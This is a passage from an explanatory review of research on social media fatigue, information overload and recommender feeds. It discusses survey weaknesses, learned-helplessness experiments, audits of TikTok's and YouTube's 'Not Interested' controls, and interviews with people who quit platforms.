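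People who thought the recommendations more precise reported more loss of control (path coefficient 0.26). The model also allowed for how fragmented the videos seemed and how much they disrupted attention, both of which went with loss of control too. Loss of control predicted addiction (0.38), and addiction predicted cognitive fatigue (0.18). Multiplying the three coefficients gives the association between precision and fatigue along this route:

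0.26 × 0.38 × 0.18 ≈ 0.018

A person who rated the recommendations one SD more precise would therefore be expected to report only 0.018 SD more fatigue through lost control and addiction. This is tiny, but Bai and Liu did not test a direct path from precision to fatigue, so the total association could be larger. They also found four combinations of conditions that reliably went with high fatigue. Precise recommendations were present in two and absent from the other two.

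The link with loss of control is stronger, but causation could run in either direction. Precise recommendations may make an app hard to put down, or people who struggle to put it down may conclude that the algorithm knows them very well.

The surveys hint that poor recommendations are tiring and good ones are hard to resist. Wang and Tang found more fatigue among people who saw many low-quality videos, and Bai and Liu found less control among those with precise recommendations. Both results would fit the Kleinberg model, where posts can be valuable, moreish or both. The surveys leave open whether relevance reduces information overload. Bai and Liu did not measure overload, and Lee and colleagues found no relationship between relevance and overload in their 2016 survey. Liu and colleagues advise platforms to reduce overload by recommending relevant content, and give Douyin as an example, but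 their meta-analysis did not test this.

### Which comes first

The arrows in a path model show the causal directions that the researchers assumed. Overload might cause fatigue, or tired people might find an ordinary number of posts too much. Someone who has already decided to leave may also remember the app as exhausting.

The statistics can't show whether overload causes fatigue or fatigue causes overload. Liu and colleagues report pooled correlations of 0.48 between information overload and fatigue, 0.50 between fatigue and discontinuous use, and 0.39 between information overload and discontinuous use. Models with either causal direction can reproduce all three correlations exactly, so a good fit is no reason to prefer one over the other.

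Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Fatigue*, gave 862 students at four Chinese universities the same questionnaire twice, two months apart. They tested whether students who started with more fear of missing out later reported more fatigue than their initial fatigue would predict, and whether students who started with more fatigue later reported more fear of missing out than their initial level would predict.

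Both predictions held. In raw scale points, the coefficient was 0.067 from fear of missing out to later fatigue and 0.156 from fatigue to later fear of missing out. The two effects are nearly equal, at about 0.10 and 0.12, when converted into standard deviations using the correlations that Yao and colleagues report. The raw coefficients differ more because scores for fear of missing out are more spread out than scores for fatigue.

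They are also much smaller than the correlations between the two measures on the same day, which were 0.34 in the first round and 0.42 in the second. A researcher with only one round of data could easily have mistaken the whole correlation for the effect of fear of missing out on fatigue. Even the smaller figures may not be causal, because two rounds are too few to separate changes within a person from stable differences between people, such as a general tendency to worry. The study also did not measure overload, so it tests only a related part of the theory.

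Researchers can also account for stable differences between people by asking each person about different posts. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, each student rated posts in four conditions, and greater fatigue predicted a stronger intention to pause browsing. A student's general gloominess is less likely to explain this result, because it would affect all four sets of answers. But the students reported their fatigue and intention at the same time, so it is unclear which influenced the other.

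### Answers from the same questionnaire

When one person answers every question in a single sitting, the answers can be correlated for reasons unrelated to social media. Some people agree with most statements, and a bad mood can make every answer more negative. Researchers call the resulting distortion common-method bias.

A simple example shows how large it could be. Suppose overload and fatigue have a true correlation of 0.30, and that a general tendency to answer negatively accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in each score. The questionnaire would then show a correlation of

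0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.44

If the true correlation were zero, the questionnaire would still show a correlation of 0.20. Nobody knows how strong such tendencies are in the surveys that the meta-analyses pool, so their effect can't be subtracted from the averages.

Many studies check for the problem with Harman's single-factor test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor could explain. Researchers usually treat anything below 50 per cent as reassuring. The figure was 30 per cent in the TikTok survey by Zhang and colleagues and 38 per cent in the survey of AI videos. A survey with a shared tendency as strong as the one in the example could easily pass this test. Wang and Tang acknowledge that the test has little power to detect bias and cannot rule it out.

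The questions may also overlap. Wang and Tang note that some of their questions on overload and some on fatigue refer to attention and processing information. They found that the two sets of answers were distinct enough to treat as separate measures, with a correlation of 0.61 after allowing for measurement error. Still, a person who agrees that AI videos take a lot of effort to process is partly saying that they are tiring.

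### Who takes part

Few of these surveys use random samples. Wang and Tang shared their questionnaire through WeChat, Xiaohongshu and other online networks, while Bai and Liu paid people about $5 to complete theirs. Such samples can show a relationship among the people who took part, but they give a poor estimate of how many users feel overloaded.

Surveys of current users also miss people who have already quit. If the most overloaded users are among them, the sample will contain people who tolerate overload well or have a strong reason to stay, and the survey could underestimate the effect of overload on leaving. Wang and Tang required participants to use short-video apps at least three days a week, which would exclude anyone who had already cut back to weekends.

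The research is also concentrated in a few countries. Feng and colleagues report that 52 per cent of their studies came from China, Korea, Japan and Taiwan. *Are Fatigued Users Fleeing Social Media?*, a meta-analysis by Chen, Sun and colleagues that also includes work published in Chinese, lists 96 studies of fatigue and discontinuous use, 71 of which took place in China.

### Intention in place of behaviour

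The list by Chen and colleagues also records whether each study asked about the intention to quit or about actual behaviour.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Intention only | 57 |
| Behaviour only | 19 |
| Intention and behaviour, with a separate measure of each | 8 |
| A measure that mixed the two, sometimes alongside intention | 12 |
| Total | 96 |

Only 27 of the 96 studies (28 per cent) measured behaviour separately. Those measures were probably self-reported, since every study whose method is given in the list used online or paper questionnaires. A participant who reported using WeChat less may therefore not have done so.

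Asking people whether they intend to quit is cheaper than tracking them for months, but people can report an intention without acting on it. The correlation between fatigue and intention to quit is also particularly vulnerable to common-method bias, because the same bad mood can produce both a high fatigue score and a firm intention to leave.

Researchers also define quitting differently. Feng and colleagues define discontinuance as a decision to stop using all one's previous social media applications, temporarily or permanently, and exclude switching to another platform. Liu and colleagues include switching, cutting back and reading without posting. They acknowledge that most users who tire of social media become less active rather than leave completely. A correlation of 0.50 between fatigue and discontinuous use therefore doesn't measure the proportion of fatigued users who leave.

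### Why surveys rarely isolate the recommender system

Suppose two people both say their feeds are full of tiresome videos. One person's recommender system keeps selecting such videos from a varied pool. The other person uses an app where most new videos are tiresome, so any ranking would deliver plenty of them. They could give identical answers to a questionnaire, although changing the ranking would help only the first person.

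Wang and Tang raise the related possibility that users mistake repetition for a flood of AI-generated content, since recommender systems often show people similar topics and formats whoever made the videos. They could not test this with their questionnaire, which measured how common people thought AI videos were but not what the apps had shown them. They suggest combining surveys with platform logs, analysis of the videos or experiments.

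Questions about the algorithm have the same weakness. Bai and Liu asked people how precise Douyin's recommendations were, so the answers reflected what they believed about the system. A user might rate recommendations as precise because the system predicts well, because they have narrow tastes that are easy to satisfy, or because they have just watched something they liked.

Most surveys don't ask about the algorithm. In their review of research on leaving social media, Farooq and colleagues found that most of the reasons studied concerned individuals or their relationships. Many of the platforms in these studies also rely little on recommendations. Of the 96 studies Chen and colleagues list, 31 dealt only with WeChat, which is primarily a messaging app, and just 11 dealt with short video. This may help explain why the meta-analyses find strong results for communication overload, since people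 on a messaging app have plenty of messages to answer.

Comparing platforms would not show whether ranking causes overload. If TikTok users felt more overloaded than WeChat users, the reason could be the ranking, the videos, the endless scroll or the kind of person who chooses TikTok. Within one app, everyone has a ranked feed, so a survey has no users without one to compare them with.

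## Learned helplessness: the theory, tests of feed controls and user surveys

Some people are tired of a platform but don't plan to leave it. They may have tried to change what they see, failed, and stopped trying. This counts as learned helplessness only if they stay passive even when trying would work, so a feed could make people feel powerless without causing learned helplessness.

### The original experiments

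In the 1960s, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, found by accident that dogs given electric shocks in one apparatus later failed to escape shocks in another. The dogs only had to jump a barrier, which other dogs learned to do easily. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts that Overmier and Martin Seligman speculated that the dogs had learned to be helpless because nothing they did during the first shocks had made any difference.

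In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested this idea on three groups of eight dogs, separating the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. They strapped the first group into harnesses and gave each dog 64 shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received shocks that lasted as long, on average, as the first group's, but pressing the panel did nothing. These dogs typically stopped pressing it after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

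A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial, the lights went off, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier between the compartments.

| Earlier experience | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27 seconds | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
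| Equivalent shocks with no control | 48 seconds | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 26 seconds | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

Since the first two groups had received equivalent shocks, the difference between them must have come from control. A week later, five of the six dogs in the second group that had failed still failed on every trial. In another experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape shocks in the box still escaped normally there after a session of inescapable shocks. Dogs whose first shocks in the box were also inescapable were not protected in this way.

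Seligman and Maier described what the helpless dogs had learned in terms of probabilities. An outcome is uncontrollable if, for every action available,

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | no action)

For the second group, a shock was equally likely to end whether or not the dog pressed the panel. If any action changes the probability that the shock ends, the animal has some control, even if the action often fails.

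### From dogs to people

*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) describes an experiment that Donald Hiroto carried out with college students in 1974. One group could stop a loud noise by pushing a button four times, a second had no control over the noise, and a third heard none. All the students then faced a noise they could stop by moving a lever. The first and third groups quickly learned to do so, while the typical student in the second group sat and listened.

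Abramson and colleagues thought the original theory could not explain why some people become helpless in one situation and others in many. In their reformulation, people who find they have no control ask why. Their answer shapes whether they expect to have control in future, and expecting to have none makes them passive.

Suppose a TikTok user keeps marking diet videos "Not Interested" but still sees them. If the user concludes that nobody can control the algorithm, Abramson and colleagues would call this universal helplessness. If the user thinks other people can control it, this is personal helplessness, which also lowers self-esteem. A user who blames something specific to TikTok may still try the controls on Instagram, but one who blames all algorithms probably won't. Someone who blames a temporary fault may try again next week.

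Psychologists disagreed about how much these explanations matter. In a 1976 experiment, *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people who had failed at unsolvable problems did much better on a later task if they blamed the problems rather than themselves. The paper concludes that failure produces helplessness when it makes people doubt their own competence, which would suggest that people who blame the algorithm are relatively safe from helplessness. Abramson and colleagues disagreed with the paper's conclusion, citing a 1977 experiment by Abramson in which people who blamed the task kept their self-esteem but still showed the other effects of helplessness.

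Unlike some later writers, they also don't require the belief to be mistaken. One of their examples is a father who stops trying to save his child from leukaemia, which was then incurable. They count him as helpless even though his belief is correct. A recent review, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describes a perceived lack of control that continues even though control might still be possible. This narrower meaning is more useful for feeds, because under the broader one anyone who stopped pressing a broken button could count as helpless.

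Another difficulty is that people often enjoy their feeds, whereas the experiments used shocks and loud noises. Abramson and colleagues cite studies in which people and animals became less inclined to act after receiving rewards regardless of what they did, although one study found otherwise. Abramson and colleagues think uncontrollable good events probably don't cause sadness. People also find it harder to notice a lack of control when they are winning. An enjoyable feed might therefore make its users passive without making them unhappy.

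### The 2016 revision

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the theory's central claim, arguing that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events and that control is what animals learn. Baratta and colleagues explain how this works in rats. Shocks activate serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, making the animal fearful and less likely to escape. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells.

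The main evidence comes from experiments that changed brain activity without changing whether the rats could control the shocks. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region, rats could still end shocks by turning a wheel, but having control no longer protected them. When researchers activated the region during inescapable shocks, rats later escaped normally despite having had no control. Control could also have a lasting effect, as adolescent rats that had learned to end shocks were still resistant to the effects of inescapable shocks eight weeks later.

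The revision also helps explain why helplessness in animals usually lasts only two or three days, which seems too short if they have learned a general lesson. The serotonin cells stay unusually sensitive for about that long. The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* welcomes the use of neuroscience to test a psychological theory but questions whether the evidence is sufficient.

Performing an action that works may not be enough to protect against helplessness. Female rats learned to end the shocks as well as males did but gained no protection. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to the females' greater reliance on habit, which doesn't depend on whether an action causes an outcome. When the researchers shifted the females away from habit, control protected them too. Nobody knows whether people differ in the same way, but the result suggests that someone who rejects videos automatically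 might gain less from doing so than someone who notices the feed changing.

The two versions of the theory have different implications for design. In the original version, people learn to give up when a button does nothing, so removing it could help. In the revised version, people become passive after long enough exposure to something unpleasant unless they detect that they have control, so they need a button that visibly works. But a run of irritating videos is much milder than 64 electric shocks, and users can escape the videos by putting the phone down.

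### Three tests for a feed

The original theory can explain passivity among social media users only if their actions make no difference to what the feed shows, they come to expect this, and they then stay passive in a situation where action would work. The 2016 revision changes the second of these conditions, since people might become passive because they had never detected any control, without having learned that they lacked it.

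All three conditions concern control over the feed, which is different from control over one's own scrolling. A person may be able to remove every football clip from TikTok and still be unable to stop watching at midnight. People who quit and tell interviewers that they had lost control may mean either kind. Autoplay mainly concerns control over when to stop, and researchers have studied its effect on the sense of agency in the laboratory.

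### Whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works

TikTok users can mark a video "Not Interested" by pressing and holding it or opening the Share menu. Some users complain that this has no effect. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the option with automated accounts in the mobile app.

They gave several accounts the same viewing history by recording the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sending equivalent data from new accounts. In a check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. If copied accounts then behaved differently and received different feeds, the behaviour was the likely cause.

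To establish an interest, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model labelled videos as on or off topic, and its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 per cent of the time. By the end, on-topic videos made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for both the cooking and sports betting accounts, and 38 per cent for the fitness accounts. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5 per cent of the feed was cooking, 1.5 per cent was fitness and 1.5 per cent was sports betting.

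Kaplan and colleagues then compared three ways of treating cooking videos, using two accounts for each and 200 more videos per account.

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skipped every video | 16% |
| Marked cooking videos "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts that used the button saw 84 per cent fewer cooking videos than those that kept watching, and their feeds were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The probability that the next video was about cooking was about 0.05 with the button and 0.31 with continued watching. Because these probabilities differ, the accounts had control in the theory's sense. Skipping worked too, so a user who swipes quickly past unwanted videos without ever using the button is not passive.

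The researchers repeated the comparison of skipping with the button five times for each topic. The accounts using the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, even though TikTok can treat watching as a sign of interest. The button still reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs. In the other five, skipping was about as effective.

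In a final stage, some accounts kept skipping or rejecting videos on the topic while others went back to watching them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had gone back saw significantly more of the topic across 200 videos than its counterpart that had kept skipping or rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
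| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore gave more lasting protection than skipping, although five runs are too few to say much about differences between topics. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that rejected topics may return within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. However, the accounts in the experiment also started watching the topic again, which gave TikTok a new reason to recommend it. To test whether the button's effect fades by itself, researchers would need accounts that stop pressing it but keep skipping the videos.

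A person can control a feed that responds to their most recent actions, but it may be hard to control in the way they want. Someone might reject fitness videos on Monday and then watch six of them on Friday while tired. In the Kleinberg model's terms, the user's impulsive side has undone what their reflective side did. The recommender system contributes to the problem if it gives Friday's viewing more weight than Monday's rejection.

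The automated accounts also rejected videos consistently and had no other interests, while a person might press the button twice, see another unwanted video and conclude that the button was useless. But a person might also watch something new, which would help to replace the unwanted topic. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect. At 4.75 per cent, one video in 21 is still about cooking, and the same rate for sports betting could be too high for someone avoiding it because of a gambling problem.

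### Earlier evidence from YouTube

Mozilla's earlier audit of YouTube, *Does this button work?* (2022), was less encouraging. For the study, 22,722 volunteers shared data through a tool that recorded their recommendations. In a randomised experiment, Mozilla measured how well each control prevented recommendations similar to a video the person had rejected.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
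|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In a statement that 9to5Google reported, a YouTube spokesperson objected that the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. If so, some users were pressing a button to do something it was not meant to do, which would look to them much the same as the button failing.

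The 11 per cent for YouTube and 84 per cent for TikTok are not directly comparable. Mozilla studied people's real accounts and counted videos similar to a particular rejected one, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted all videos on a topic and compared rejecting them with continuing to watch them. Neither audit found that users had no control, so strictly speaking neither platform meets the first test for learned helplessness, though YouTube's weaker buttons came close.

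### Whether users expect their actions to fail

People may believe they have no control even when they have some. Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 participants and reports that people felt YouTube's controls did not change their recommendations at all. They were too pessimistic, since blocking a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations. The survey is the best evidence that users expect to fail, but the participants had volunteered for a project called RegretsReporter and may have been unusually dissatisfied. Many also tried one control after another rather than giving up, and some turned to privacy tools or changed how they watched videos.

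Knowing more about algorithms might also discourage people. *When knowing more means doing less*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about recommendation algorithms tended to rate social media content as less reliable (r = −0.40) and to think they saw a narrower range of views (r = −0.20). They were also less inclined to correct misinformation, for example by warning others or reporting a post (r = −0.23).

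The study suggests that the explanation may be algorithmic cynicism, the belief that one's efforts cannot change what an algorithm shows. This extends privacy cynicism, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2016 to explain why people who worry about their data do little to protect it. But the survey did not measure algorithmic cynicism. Someone who knows how ranking works might avoid replying to a false post because replies could spread it further, rather than out of despair.

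The results are also modest. Knowledge was negatively correlated with willingness to correct misinformation (r = −0.23), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation. On its own, it had no clear correlation with willingness to seek out opposing views (r = −0.08), and a negative relationship appeared only in a more complex model. The survey had no questions about whether people used feed controls or planned to quit.

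The survey also found that people who used social media more often knew less about algorithms, which fits poorly with a helplessness explanation. If long experience of an unresponsive feed taught people that they had no control, heavy users should be the most cynical, but the knowledge that supposedly leads to cynicism was more common among light users.

*Resistance or compliance?* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied whether participants were aware of algorithms while searching for information. Everyone saw items in random order, with no algorithm selecting them. Awareness still increased people's sense of power and control, and made them more willing to go along with what they saw. Under these conditions, a person who had correctly learned that nothing they did mattered should have felt less control. Telling people about algorithms therefore seems unlikely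 to make them helpless, but the experiment did not reproduce months of using feed controls that have no effect.

Researchers are still working out how awareness of algorithms affects people's sense of agency, the subject of *Resilience and disempowerment in algorithmic systems* (2026), a paper in *New Media & Society*. The effect may depend on what people think they can control. *To use or be used?*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and the University of Michigan, reviews surveys in which people who saw social media as a tool they controlled reported less depression, anxiety and stress than those who saw it as harmful and addictive. These attitudes predicted wellbeing better than time spent on social media did.

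That would fit the theory if a sense of control protects people from distress. However, the same paper notes that depression can also make people believe that little they do will help. The attitudes also concern people's control over their own use more than over recommendations. A person may not understand how TikTok's algorithm works and still find it easy to close the app after ten minutes.

### Whether passivity carries over

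The third test is the most important because it separates learned helplessness from an accurate belief that a particular control is useless. The dogs in the second group were right to stop pressing the panel, but they showed helplessness when they later failed to jump the barrier, which would have worked.

Neither the audits nor the surveys test for this kind of transfer. Kaplan and colleagues studied automated accounts, which have no expectations. Mozilla asked people how they felt about YouTube's controls but did not then give them better ones. *When knowing more means doing less* measured people's intentions without first varying how much control they had.

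An experiment could adapt the three-group design. One group would use a video app with a "Not Interested" button that worked. Each person in a second group would see the same videos as a partner in the first, but pressing the button would do nothing. A third group would not use the app. Everyone would then try a new app that showed a run of unpleasant videos and had a working button. Learned helplessness predicts that the second group would use the new button less than the other two, or be slower to discover that it worked.

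The new app would need to be different enough that people couldn't reasonably guess its button was useless too. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, took a similar precaution in experiments with students. In one, the students worked on solvable or unsolvable problems and then on anagrams, a different kind of task. For feeds, the second task might be setting filters for email or news. If people also gave up on those, they would have learned something broader from the original app than distrust of its button.

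Researchers would also have to measure passivity carefully. *Resisting by being invisible* (2026) argues that users increasingly resist algorithms in subtle, everyday ways. Someone who never opens the settings menu may still search for certain videos or swipe quickly past others to influence what the platform recommends next. Researchers who counted only the use of feed controls would wrongly classify this person as helpless.

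### Resignation, habit and fatigue

People may leave feed controls alone because they think using them isn't worth the effort. Media and communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for a related situation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to do so. They argue that resignation can be a rational response and that companies encourage it. The same reasoning could apply to feeds if the useful controls are hard to find or their effects are hard to see.

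In the cooking experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the average account saw 32 cooking videos out of 200 if it skipped everything and 9.5 if it used the "Not Interested" button. If a person takes one second to skip a video and three more to mark it "Not Interested", skipping would take 32 seconds in total and using the button would take 38. The six extra seconds are worth spending to see about 22 fewer videos if each one is upsetting, but the person has little reason to use the button if the videos are merely dull.

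Resigned users should change their behaviour once they learn that a better control exists, while helpless users should be slower to change because helplessness interferes with learning from success. Some of the dogs that had experienced inescapable shocks occasionally jumped the barrier and ended a shock, but then sat through the next one. Similarly, a helpless TikTok user would see the button remove one unwanted topic and still not use it for the next.

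Habit is a simpler explanation for much everyday scrolling. Baratta and colleagues distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what an action achieves, from habits, which depend on familiar cues. Someone who opens Instagram whenever they sit down on a train may never ask whether the feed could be better, and has not concluded that control is impossible. They would probably respond more to a change of cue, such as moving the app off the home screen, than to evidence that the button works.

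Fatigue could also make people passive, because tired users may find it too much trouble to look for the right menu, even if they know it would help. Rest should make a tired user, but not a resigned one, use the controls more. However, a break is less useful for identifying helplessness, because helplessness in animals usually fades within days too. Comparing people who have spent equally tiring hours on responsive and unresponsive feeds would be a better test.

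The four explanations can also combine. A user may try a button that has little effect, reasonably give up on it, and then scroll by habit for so long that they never notice an improved version. They would look helpless to an observer, even though they never came to believe that action was futile everywhere.

### Quitting as a form of control

Leaving a platform is a way to control what one sees. If the feed corresponds to the shocks in the box, deleting the app corresponds to jumping the barrier, which the helpless dogs did not do. A person who quits because TikTok's feed doesn't respond to their preferences may think that nobody can change the algorithm, but they still expect quitting to get them away from it.

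People who want to leave and can, but don't try, would be better candidates for learned helplessness. Some exhausted users may have given up on leaving, which could explain why Feng and colleagues found no clear link between addiction and the intention to quit. But habit would produce the same pattern, and so would having all of one's friends on the platform.

Repeatedly failing to quit could also produce personal helplessness. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled TikTok five times may decide that other people can leave but they can't, and stop trying. They would feel helpless about their own behaviour rather than the feed, so even a "Not Interested" button that worked perfectly might not help them leave.

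## People who leave: interviews and usage figures

People asked why they left a platform talk more about other people, lost time, privacy and the company than about the algorithm. Their accounts are good evidence of what leaving means to them, but weaker evidence about the recommender system, because users can't compare their feed with what another ranking would have shown them. Usage figures suggest that many people who think about leaving stay.

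### Leaving Facebook in 2012 and 2014

For *Limiting, Leaving, and (re)Lapsing*, Baumer, Adams and colleagues (2013) surveyed 410 people in the summer of 2012 about leaving Facebook or limiting their use of it. They recruited through academic mailing lists and social media, and 41 per cent of the participants were academics. At some point, 127 participants had deleted their account or deactivated it, which hides it until the user logs in again. Participants described times when they or people they knew had left or cut back, and six themes recurred.

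| Theme | Approximate share of participants |
|---|---|
| Privacy from other people | Over a quarter |
| Facebook's use of personal data | A fifth |
| Distraction from work or study | A fifth |
| Trivial posts and shallow relationships | A sixth |
| Pressure from partners, employers or others | A seventh |
| Experiences resembling addiction | A tenth |

These shares include people who had never joined and people who had only thought about leaving. Baumer and colleagues describe them as rough estimates, and someone who didn't mention addiction may still have experienced it. Work probably ranks so high because the sample contained many academics, who were especially likely to mention it.

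None of the themes is about how Facebook ranked posts. The closest is the complaint about trivial posts, made by people tired of political arguments or photographs of other people's babies. A different ranking could have hidden some of those posts, but it would have done little to help the man who disliked feeling up to date on his friends' lives without having any contact with them.

Participants who knew someone who had deactivated were also more likely to have done so themselves. Of the 280 who knew such a person, 35 per cent had deactivated, compared with 12.5 per cent of the 80 who did not. People may copy their friends, or they may have friends who dislike the same things.

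Researchers showed hundreds of thousands of Facebook users fewer posts with positive words or fewer with negative words, to see whether the users' own posts changed. When the results came out in 2014, staff at Just, a Dutch advertising firm, responded by inviting people to stay off Facebook for 99 days, and more than 40,000 pledged to do so. Baumer, Guha and colleagues (2015) analysed the firm's surveys of these volunteers in *Missing Photos, Suffering Withdrawal, or Finding Freedom*. Many critics objected that the experiment manipulated people's emotions, which is a different complaint from finding the everyday feed tiring or hard to put down.

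### Reasons people give now

The largest recent study, *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer, 2026), covers moves between platforms. Its participants, 1,000 American adults from a market research panel with quotas to match the census, mapped the platforms they had used. They drew arrows from one platform to another, chose a reason for each move from a list and could add comments. The maps contain about 3,500 moves, but participants could draw an arrow without having given up the old platform.

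Other people were a major attraction. About one move in five was to a platform that was popular, either with the public or with the participant's friends. But other people also put participants off. One found Facebook less appealing once older relatives had joined, because there were things they did not want to share with their grandmother. Another left LinkedIn on retiring, to get away from people who were still working. Interviews in *When academic leaders disconnect from social media in Finland* also found personal reasons, alongside concerns about health and security. One leader thought staying out of the public eye was part of their personality.

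Twitter was the platform where the company itself mattered most in decisions to leave. Discomfort accounted for a quarter of the moves away from Twitter, and half of those, or about one departure in eight, concerned the change of leadership when Elon Musk took over. Participants born between 1965 and 1980 also described leaving Facebook because of censorship or because they no longer trusted it with their privacy.

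Complaints about posts varied by platform. Participants called Facebook politically toxic, compared themselves with other people on Instagram and felt anxious on Twitter. One switched platforms to avoid headline news, because political stories had become too stressful regardless of how the feed was ranked. In *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a study of Nepal's ban on TikTok, people who had quit before the ban complained of inappropriate videos, including nudity.

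The Nepali quitters also said TikTok took up time and offered little that was productive. One of the young Chinese people interviewed for *A study on the relationship between the intensity of mobile social media* found it hard to concentrate on studying after too long on Douyin. In *Exploring the digital detox journey among generation Y Instagram users*, Scheppe, Seiffen and Berndt (2025) used focus groups, diaries and interviews to follow one group through a break from Instagram. They found two main motives, "gaining back control" and "self-reformation". Both could be about people's own habits as much as what Instagram showed them.

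Some people do blame the feed. A participant who had moved from Facebook to Instagram told Solomonik and colleagues, "I didn't control the algorithm." Another turned to Reddit for more control over what they saw. One of the Chinese interviewees complained that apps pushed largely repetitive content to them.

A different ranking could address some of these reasons for leaving but not others.

| Reason | Example | Could a different ranking help? |
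|---|---|---|
| The feed | The app keeps recommending videos the user has rejected | Yes |
| Posts | Political arguments, nudity or hate speech | Yes, if enough other posts are available |
| Lost time | Scrolling instead of revising for an exam | Perhaps, if the ranking is what keeps the person scrolling |
| Other people | A grandmother joins, or friends move elsewhere | Hardly |
| Privacy | An employer or former partner looks through old posts | Hardly |
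| The company | Its owner, its rules or its use of data | Only if the objection is to how it ranks posts or to the data it uses for ranking |

### How often people blame the algorithm

How often participants mention the algorithm depends heavily on whom researchers recruit and what they ask. It was not a theme among the 410 people who answered the 2012 questionnaire. Solomonik and colleagues quote three participants who complained about algorithms or manipulated feeds, but they did not count how many others shared these complaints. They based their list of reasons on earlier research into why people change platforms, so little prompted participants to mention an algorithm.

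In studies of algorithms, by contrast, nearly every participant mentions them. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023. They recruited through social media and asked volunteers to describe content they were trying to avoid, so all 14 had a complaint about their recommendations. Only one deleted the app because of it, after failing to get rid of videos about women with perfect lives who rose at 5 a.m., drank green juice and worked out for an hour. Four of the others still spent more than two hours a day on TikTok. Vera and Ghosh were not looking for quitters, so one in 14 can't be used to estimate how many people leave over unwanted videos. But the interviews do show that people can be annoyed enough to volunteer for a study and still keep watching.

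For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *When Social Media Takes Over*, Käppi (2026) interviewed young adults about overload. One said that "the algorithm is smarter than you and you lose anyways". Käppi traces the feeling of overload to how algorithms select content, constant marketing and constant demands for attention. Käppi set out to study these features, so the interviews can't show how often people would have raised them unprompted.

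A University of Bristol team relied less on memory in *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*. They had 27 people aged 14 to 19 show interviewers their real TikTok and Instagram feeds. Repeated exposure often mattered more to the participants than any single post, and videos that were supportive or enjoyable at first could become a burden when the app kept recommending similar ones. Many understood how the algorithms worked but felt unable to change what they saw. They said that the "Not Interested" option had limited effect, that upsetting topics came back, and that disagreeing with a comment counted as a sign of interest.

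The Bristol participants had not quit, so their accounts describe staying. Looking at a real feed shows what the app recommends, but not what a different ranking would have recommended to the same person, or how far that person's own viewing brought a topic back. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, rejected topics sometimes returned when accounts started watching them again. To a user, this could look as if rejecting the topic had no effect.

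Users have to guess why they are shown a video. Vera and Ghosh's participants blamed unwanted videos on a single search, on what their friends watched, or on a video that had played on a loop while they were distracted. One thought a single search had shaped their feed for five weeks. To test this, the participant would have needed a second account with the same history except for that search, as in the audit.

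A wrong guess can lead people to a less effective remedy. Nine of the 14 interviewees tried to get rid of unwanted videos by scrolling past them quickly, and only two used "Not Interested". Both methods worked in the later audit, but the button usually worked better. Some people may have concluded that TikTok was ignoring them without trying its most direct control, although TikTok may also have changed between the interviews and the audit.

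People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook the algorithm. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone* (2025), a study of young TikTok users in Germany, participants tended to miss how the algorithm might expose them to manipulation. Someone who quits after losing an hour to TikTok will probably say that it wastes time. An interviewer would then record the reason as lost time, even though the ranking may have kept that person watching. The rarity of complaints about algorithms is therefore poor evidence that algorithms do no harm.

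People may also misremember why they left. Participants in the study of platform moves were 45 years old on average, and some were explaining why they had left MySpace. Solomonik and colleagues warn that such recollections are prone to nostalgia and reflect what people now believe about a platform. For example, someone who left Twitter mainly because their friends had stopped posting may remember leaving as a protest against Musk.

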